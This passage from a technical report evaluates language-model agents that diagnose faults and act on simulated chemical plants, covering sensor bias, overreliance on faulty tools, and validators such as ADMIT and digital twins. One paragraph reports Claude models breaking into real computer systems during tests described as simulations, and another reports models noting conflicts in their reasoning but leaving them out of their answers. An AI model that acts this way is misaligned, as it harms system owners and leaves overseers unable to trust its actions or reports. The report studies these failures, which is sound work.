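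The most important limitation for faulty instruments is that none of the six possible answers was a sensor fault. The models had to choose between normal operation, a change in feed composition, warmer cooling water, the loss of feed A, a slow change in the reaction and a sticking valve. If the flow meter on feed A had failed and read zero, its controller would have opened the valve, and "loss of feed A" would have been the closest answer. The experiment measures how well models choose between two opinions about an upset, but not whether they would detect that the reading itself was wrong.

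### Evidence that resists bad advice

In a separate experiment on vibrating bearings, Kim changed the evidence instead of the instructions. Some prompts contained a general summary of the vibration, while others listed the frequencies at which each kind of defect should appear and the signal strength at those frequencies. Kim then told the models that an engineer suspected a particular defect, without revealing that it was the wrong one. Among cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both kinds of evidence, this suggestion overturned 34.1% of the answers with the general summary, after subtracting changes due to chance. With the specific frequencies, it overturned 9.5%.

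Regrouping the Tennessee Eastman readings by equipment had no such benefit. This suggests that a model needs the result of a physical calculation, not just rearranged readings. For the tank, the model would receive the mass balance residual, "level rising by 20 cubic metres an hour more than the flow meters explain", along with the readings.

More specific evidence can also make a model raise more false alarms. On another set of bearings, adding it nearly eliminated missed defects, but the share of healthy bearings that the models called defective rose from 26.1% to 87.5%. A plant would have to test any such prompt on plenty of data from normal operation before relying on it.

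### Using an output that looks wrong

Kim's models mostly trusted a correct specialist too little, but models in other tests have trusted a broken tool too much. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations, then altered what these tools returned.

On average, the models repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases with plausible errors in the search results, 40.1% of cases with false summaries and 35.5% of cases with wrong calculations. Without a tool, the models solved 85.3% of the arithmetic problems. When the calculator returned a moderately wrong number for a problem they could solve unaided, they adopted that number a third of the time.

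The models sometimes detected the error in their written reasoning but still repeated it in their answers. Yang and colleagues examined cases in which two Qwen models gave the calculator's wrong answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these cases for one model and 96% for the other, and it contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Across the search and calculator tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. Without Muse, the model that produced most of the warnings, the figure was 1.5%.

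Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong results when they came from a calculator tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. The conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool again. Even so, a test that pastes sensor readings into a prompt may be a poor guide to how an agent treats readings it fetches through a tool.

None of these tools was a plant instrument. A model can check a multiplication against its own calculation, but it has no independent knowledge of the water level, so believing a level reading is often reasonable. The more worrying result for a plant is that a model can note a conflict while reasoning and leave it out of its answer. An operator who reads "the level is 3.2 metres" can't know that the model had noted a conflict with the flow meters. Software could compute that conflict separately and attach it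 to every diagnosis, whatever the model writes.

Yang and colleagues also tested remedies. An instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut the adoption of wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. Labelling search results as low-reliability cut adoption only from 75.4% to 70.3%. If sensor status flags work the same way, marking a reading "uncertain" or "bad" will not reliably stop a model from using it. A program that withholds bad values, or requests a second measurement before the model answers, doesn't depend on the model acting on the label.

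A model can also dismiss a true signal by deciding that the situation isn't real. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that they had been told were simulations. It found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. When it showed separate copies of one model the same outputs in isolation, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This evidence comes from cybersecurity tests rather than industrial plants, but an agent that has seen many simulated emergencies might likewise dismiss a real high-pressure reading as part of an exercise.

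### Correcting readings before a model uses them

A language model can also help without judging live readings. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) uses the model only before the system starts, to read the plant's documents and record how the plant measures each variable, what role the variable plays and whether software derives it from other readings. Ordinary numerical software then uses these descriptions to correct biased, delayed or stale readings.

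The documents matter because past data can't always show which readings are independent. Suppose the tank's control system calculates volume from the level reading. The two will agree perfectly even when the level sensor is wrong. A purely statistical method might therefore pick volume as the best check on level, but the documents would show that volume is calculated from the level reading and so can't reveal a fault in the level sensor.

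For each reading, the software estimates a reference value from up to six recent values of other variables, leaving out the reading itself. It then calculates

*d* = *p* × |reading − reference| / *s*,

where *s* is the usual gap between the two in healthy data and *p* measures how well the other variables support the reference. To avoid "correcting" a real change in the process, it subtracts the median *d* of the other readings. If everything moves at once, the median is high and little or nothing is left to correct. If the remainder is larger than 95% of the values in healthy data, the software moves the reading part of the way:

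corrected reading = (1 − *w*) × reading + *w* × reference.

The weight *w* is larger when the conflict is rarer and the reference is more reliable. If the tank's level sensor reads 3.2 metres, the reference is 2.0 metres and *w* is 0.8, the corrected level is 2.24 metres.

Zong and colleagues tested the method with eight forecasting networks on data from heating steel ladles, thickening mine waste and a simulated penicillin fermentation. It reduced average forecasting error by 30.7% on the ordinary test data, and by 80.3% after they added artificial errors such as bias, drift, spikes and missing values. They added no artificial delays, although some of the ordinary tests on mine waste included delayed signals.

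The descriptions contributed a good part of the gain. For one network on the corrupted penicillin data, the full method cut the error by 72%. When the software chose its references by correlation instead, the error fell by 44%, and when Zong and colleagues shuffled the descriptions among the variables, it fell by 20%.

The protection against erasing a real upset is weaker than these results suggest. In one test, all 22 correctable readings in the fermentation shifted together, and the software rightly left them alone. But many upsets disturb only a few readings, and in the earlier example of a seizing pump bearing, only the motor current rises. The median of the other readings remains low, so the software could treat the true current as a sensor error and pull it back towards normal. Forecasts also improved in the penicillin batches with process faults, but a better forecast of penicillin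 doesn't show that every correction was right. As with reconciled values, anyone looking for upsets also needs the original readings.

Zong and colleagues say the method's main limitation is outdated documents. If a language model relied on an outdated calibration sheet like the one at Texas City, it would give the software a wrong description of the instrument, and nothing in the sheet would reveal the error.

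## Language-model agents with authority over a plant

The tests in the previous section ended when the model gave its diagnosis. Two studies from 2026 also let language models act on a simulated chemical plant, where a wrong diagnosis could cause a trip. In both, the models worked above the regulatory loops and could not alter the protective trips.

### Reasoning models above the Tennessee Eastman loops

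Alhazmi placed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, above the control loops of the Tennessee Eastman process. Software called the model when a new alarm sounded and at two-hour intervals, with a budget of 12 calls in a 48-hour run. Each call had five steps:

1. Software summarised the last four hours of measurements. Besides the trends and limits described in the first section, the summary listed any mass-balance residual larger than twice its recent scatter.
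2. The model could try out actions on a simulator.
3. It returned one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could change a setpoint, switch on one of two protective control features, run a prepared procedure such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or order a shutdown.
4. A validator checked the action against fixed limits. For setpoint changes and the protective features, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. The model could revise a rejected proposal once.
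5. An accepted action took effect three simulated minutes later.

The basic loops could handle five of the 13 scenarios unaided. Five others ended in a high-pressure trip unless something intervened, and the last three required a change of product grade that the basic loops could not follow. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs. A run succeeded if the plant was still within its limits after 48 hours, and an orderly shutdown counted as a failure.

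| Supervisor | Successful runs (of 39) | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| None, basic loops only | 24 | None |
| Engineered advanced control | 39 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

The differences between the models are small enough to be due to chance. Even 39 successes in 39 independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

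The task was also easier than the table suggests. The basic loops failed because Alhazmi had switched off two parts of a published control strategy, one that corrects the mix of reactants and one that cuts production as a limit approaches. The models could switch both back on. A fixed rule table that responded to alarms with standard actions kept the plant within its limits as well as the models did. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language-model agent when a rule base already captures the problem.

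The main model named the correct cause in all 15 runs of the scenarios in which the plant would otherwise have tripped, while the rule table did so in 2. But the rule table was not built to diagnose anything, and the scoring was generous because a run counted as correct if any of the model's calls returned the right label. Accuracy was lower when Alhazmi counted only the final diagnosis.

In one pair of runs, the diagnosis did seem to determine the outcome. In both, the plant was running at high production with the wrong reactant mix. With low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve and switched on the wrong protective feature, and a vessel overfilled after 11.6 hours. With high effort and the same noise, it identified the wrong mix, switched on the feature that corrects it and cut production in stages, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours.

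The wording of the summary also mattered. At first it listed the target product grade next to the measured value without stating the difference. In one scenario, the main model did nothing in all three runs, and the grade stayed 13.6 percentage points from its target. After Alhazmi added the difference as a separate item, the model corrected the grade every time. This suggests that a conflict between two instruments should also appear as its own item, as the balance residuals do.

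### Needless interventions

Across the four configurations in the table, the right response in 60 runs was to do nothing, but the models intervened in 42 of them. In 41 of those 42 runs, intervening did no serious harm. In the remaining run, GLM-5.2 caused a trip. It diagnosed several simultaneous faults when there was only a disturbance that would have passed by itself. It then switched on both protective features, cut production and moved setpoints until a vessel ran empty after 16.5 hours.

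Only two other runs with a model in charge ended in a trip. One was the run with the misdiagnosed valve. In the other, GLM-5.2 made a correct diagnosis but then switched to a different one, and its corrections for the second diagnosis overfilled a vessel.

The validator stopped none of these three trips, because each action was acceptable by itself and the harm came from the sequence. The main model still succeeded in all 39 runs when Alhazmi removed the six-hour simulation, and then the whole validator. The simulation had never rejected any of that model's proposals. These results are good evidence about the model's decisions in these scenarios, but the main runs hardly tested the validator.

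The 12 permitted diagnoses included "sensor fault", an option Kim's test lacked, but it was never the right answer because every scenario used a real disturbance or a changed target. The study therefore can't show whether a model would recognise a false reading, though the needless interventions suggest that it might well act on one. Cutting production in response to a false pressure alarm would usually do no harm beyond some lost output, but a series of corrections could end as GLM-5.2's did.

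### A pressure sensor that reads low

*OperAItor* does include a sensor fault, which makes the pressure transmitter on a simulated reactor read 1.2 bar low. Its 20 scenarios combine ten faults, and the other nine are process upsets, such as failed pumps, a leaking drum and a loss of cooling. In the simulated plant, the heated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the liquids. The plant has eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks, six of which shut it down.

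The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, so the reading drops to 1.8 bar. The pressure controller responds by closing the hydrogen vent, and the real pressure rises. If nothing intervened, the reading would return to normal with the real pressure at 4.2 bar, as in the earlier examples of feedback hiding a fault. But the first high-pressure interlock acts at 4.0 bar, when the control system's reading is 2.8 bar. Because that reading is below normal, an operator could easily mistake the interlock's action for a false trip.

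That interlock opens the vent and stops the heating but leaves the feed running. Without an agent, the plant stops about three hours after the fault because the vessel at the bottom of the column overfills. This probably happens because the cooler reactor converts less isopropanol, and the rest collects in the vessel. The trip that ends the run is therefore in a different part of the plant from the faulty sensor.

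Five of the scenarios include this bias. The table compares how long the plant runs without an agent when the bias is present and when only the other faults are present.

| Faults | Minutes to plant stop with the bias | Minutes to plant stop without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias alone | 188 | Never |
| Bias, then a failed pump at the column's bottom | 40 | 39 |
| Bias, then a leaking drum | 37 | 36 |
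| Restricted vent, then bias | 167 | 168 |
| Lost condenser cooling, then bias and a failed reflux pump | 10 | 10 |

In the last four rows, the bias has little effect on when the plant stops. Those scenarios mainly test whether an agent can handle the other faults while one reading is wrong. The sensor fault is itself the threat only in the first scenario.

Most agents failed to keep the plant running in seven scenarios, which included the leaking drum and the lost cooling but not the other three scenarios with the bias. Agents based on the three larger models typically had about seven plant stops in total, so they probably kept the plant running most of the time in those other three scenarios. For the failed pump, the agent only had to start the standby pump.

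An agent could survive the bias without recognising it by cutting production until the sensor recovered, because the simulation removes the fault ten minutes after the plant would have stopped without an agent. The agents also had no command for rejecting a reading or switching to another transmitter. The closest substitute was the pressure setpoint, which they could lower to 2.5 bar. With the bias, that would hold the real pressure at 3.7 bar, safely below the interlock. But lowering the setpoint would look absurd to anyone who believed the reading, because the pressure would already seem far too low.

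### Detecting the bias and naming it

*OperAItor* monitors the plant with principal component analysis of 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight controllers. In a separate test, it confirmed the pressure bias within one minute, although a sudden error of 1.2 bar in 3.0 is easy to detect. The squared prediction error rose first, as is typical of a sensor fault. The large rise in T² came only at about 47 minutes, after the false reading had disturbed the process. The system took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradual loss of vent capacity.

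Naming the fault was harder. Three programs ranked the possible faults as soon as the monitor had confirmed that something was wrong.

| Diagnostic program | A true fault ranked first (of 20) | A true fault in the top three (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed matching of symptoms | 14 | 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15 | 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18 | 20 |

Half of the scenarios contain two or three faults, and ranking any of them first counted as correct. A program could be marked correct on the scenario with the bias and the failed pump by naming only the pump, so the table doesn't show how often each program found the bias.

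Many of the errors were confusions between faults with similar early symptoms, including a restricted vent, which is a process upset, and a biased pressure sensor, which is a sensor fault. Telling these two categories apart is the central problem of this report, and they were confused even though the test had only ten kinds of fault. One likely cause is that the monitor ranks variables by their contributions, which are the same for a rise and a fall, so both faults put reactor pressure near the top of the list. The direction of the change would distinguish them, because a restricted vent raises the pressure reading and the controller opens the vent, whereas the bias lowers the reading and the controller closes it.

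The confusion did less harm here than it could elsewhere, because the real pressure is rising in both cases and cutting the feed or opening the separate blowdown valve helps in either. If the transmitter had read 1.2 bar too high, the controller would have opened the vent and lowered the real pressure, and an agent that diagnosed a restricted vent would have lowered it further. *OperAItor* includes no such scenario.

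### Choosing an action once the fault is known

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a sensible response. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues tested agents on a simulated unit that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth. A monitoring program gave the agents the diagnosis, which in one scenario was a failed sensor. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten runs of that scenario, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in six. GPT-4o-mini mistakenly sent the liquid through a bypass although the normal route still worked, as if the pipework had failed, even though the diagnosis was in its prompt. Feedback from a validator on the model's errors rescued only a third of the runs that needed correction.

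Related agents have mostly dealt with real upsets or disturbances. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the design to clear the effects of a blocked pipe in a simulated mixing unit, after a few rejected attempts. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) let a model set the power of two heaters on a small laboratory rig, and it held the average temperature about as well as a conventional controller.

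*OperAItor* gives a more worrying example of models misusing correct information. In repeated trials on selected scenarios, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid back to the column while the drum that supplied it was draining, even when the prompt contained the drum's level and a description of how the loops worked. If models can overlook a correct reading in the prompt, warning them that a reading is false may not be enough either.

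### Five ways to check a proposal

*OperAItor* compares five arrangements for checking an agent's proposal before it reaches the plant. The simplest only confirms that the command exists and is within its permitted range. In the second, another copy of the language model judges the proposal. The third simulates the next 30 minutes on a digital twin, a running copy of the plant model.

The other two apply a set of fixed checks called ADMIT. The agent has to submit a record with its proposal, and software checks in order that

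- the record is complete,
- the evidence it cites is in a trusted record of plant data,
- it names the relevant hazard, and
- the agent has the authority and has listed the required procedural steps.

One version stops there, and the other adds a 30-minute simulation. A proposal that fails any check can't proceed.

The next table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopped. Without an agent, 18 did. GPT-5 nano appears twice because one set of runs let it decide every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other set, it normally made one decision per fault, as the other models did, unless a new urgent alarm or pump failure followed.

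| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command format only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMIT without simulation | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ADMIT with simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. All four models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The checks seem to have helped most where an agent had many chances to do damage, as GPT-5 nano did in the first column. In one of those runs, a drum was leaking and an unchecked agent lowered the target for its level. That drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped after 13 minutes rather than 36. The digital twin led to a production cut instead, which kept the plant running until the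 leak ended.

The large improvement for Llama 3.2 probably has a different cause. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the model did nothing with only the format check, but started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes with the first version of ADMIT. Checks that only blocked bad actions could not have had this effect. Filling in the record, or receiving the reasons for a rejection, may have steered the model towards a usable command.

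The second language model was the least dependable check. It approved some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that might have helped. It was the same model as the one it checked, so the two were likely to make the same mistakes.

### What the trusted record leaves unchecked

The evidence check is the part of ADMIT most relevant to false readings. Software builds the trusted record from current measurements, alarms, pump states and monitoring statistics. ADMIT treats the agent's diagnosis as an untrusted hypothesis, so the agent can't justify an action by citing its own earlier conclusion. In a test with an agent designed to make inadmissible proposals, the checks blocked 12 of 20 cases, six of them because the required evidence was missing.

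But the check establishes only where a number came from, not whether it is true. When the pressure transmitter reads 1.8 bar, that figure goes into the trusted record like any other measurement. An agent could accurately cite it as evidence of low pressure and propose raising the setpoint to 3.4 bar. Because of the transmitter's bias, the real pressure would then rise toward 4.6 bar, above the 4.35 bar at which the plant stops.

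ADMIT requires the agent to verify the measurement before it changes a setpoint. This requirement adds little if the agent only has to list verification as a step, but the false pressure reading should fail the check if software has to compare it with another instrument and put the result in the trusted record.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for scoring proposed actions with the same checks. Each test scenario includes flags that show which sensors the agent can trust. If the evidence is poor, "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers, so a model isn't penalised for declining to act. Poor evidence can also narrow an agent's authority during an incident, and the agent can't regain it by arguing that a stronger action is necessary. These rules are sensible, but they assume that something else has already found the faulty sensor. The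 white paper describes two simulated plants and reports no results for any model.

### Simulations that inherit the sensor's error

Simulating an action before taking it seems to be a stronger safeguard, because a simulation can reveal effects that no rule covers. However, the simulation needs a starting state, which in a real plant comes from the instruments. The table shows what would happen to the proposal to raise the pressure setpoint to 3.4 bar.

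| | Simulation copies the true state and the fault | Simulation starts from the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the start | 3.0 bar | 1.8 bar |
| Pressure the loop is heading for | 4.6 bar | 3.4 bar |
| Verdict, if the simulation runs long enough | Reject | Accept |

*OperAItor*'s simulations work as described in the middle column. The digital twin copies the plant's true state and every active fault, including the bias, so the validator in effect already has the diagnosis that the agent is trying to find. *OperAItor* calls it an oracle for this reason. The results for the digital twin and for ADMIT with simulation therefore show what a perfect simulation can contribute, yet neither did consistently better than ADMIT without simulation.

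Alhazmi's simulator is closer to the last column. It starts from an estimate based on the measurements, without information about the disturbance. In the scenarios where the plant would otherwise trip, reactor pressure under the main model peaked at 2,774 kilopascals on average, 226 below the trip point. If the pressure transmitter had read 226 kilopascals low and the model had kept the same indicated peak, the plant would have tripped. The validator would have been little help, because it runs the same simulator as the model from the same estimate.

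A validator could reduce this weakness by running the simulation twice, once from the readings and once on the assumption that the doubtful sensor is wrong, and approving an action only if it is safe in both runs. In the example, the second run would lead the validator to reject the action. Neither study tried this. The method would also miss faults that nobody had thought of, since, as Vyas and colleagues note in *From Detection to Action*, a digital twin can check actions only against faults that engineers have modelled in advance.

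As in Alhazmi's simulator, *OperAItor*'s protective trips respond to the true state of the plant, which is equivalent to having a separate safety sensor that never fails. This limits the damage from every mistake described here. If *OperAItor*'s high-pressure interlocks had used the biased transmitter, the reactor would have settled at 4.2 bar while the screen showed 3.0 bar, and no interlock would have acted on the pressure.

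### Time to decide

*OperAItor* stops the simulated clock while the agent and the validator work, so a slow decision does not affect the simulated plant through delay. Some of the average times per decision were long.

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command format only | 8 s | 66 s | 76 s |
| Second language model | 20 s | 96 s | 66 s |
| Digital twin | 118 s | 336 s | 405 s |
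| ADMIT without simulation | 28 s | 219 s | 196 s |
| ADMIT with simulation | 99 s | 398 s | 361 s |

The plant stops 414 seconds after the reflux pump fails. If the simulation clock had kept running while the model worked, Mistral with the digital twin would have decided, on average, nine seconds before the stop, even if the software had called it the instant the pump failed. The published counts of plant stops don't include the time the models took to decide. Alhazmi added a delay, but it was always three simulated minutes, however long the model took. Qwen3 and Mistral ran on local hardware, and faster machines would shorten their decision times.

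Time is much less of a constraint for the sensor fault. The bias alone takes more than three hours to stop the plant, so even a seven-minute decision would leave time to compare the transmitter with another gauge. The agents in these studies had no way to request that comparison. *OperAItor*'s diagnosis prompt tells the model to list checks an operator could make to distinguish the possible faults, but the only simulated operator in the benchmark resets interlocks, and only after the faults have ended.
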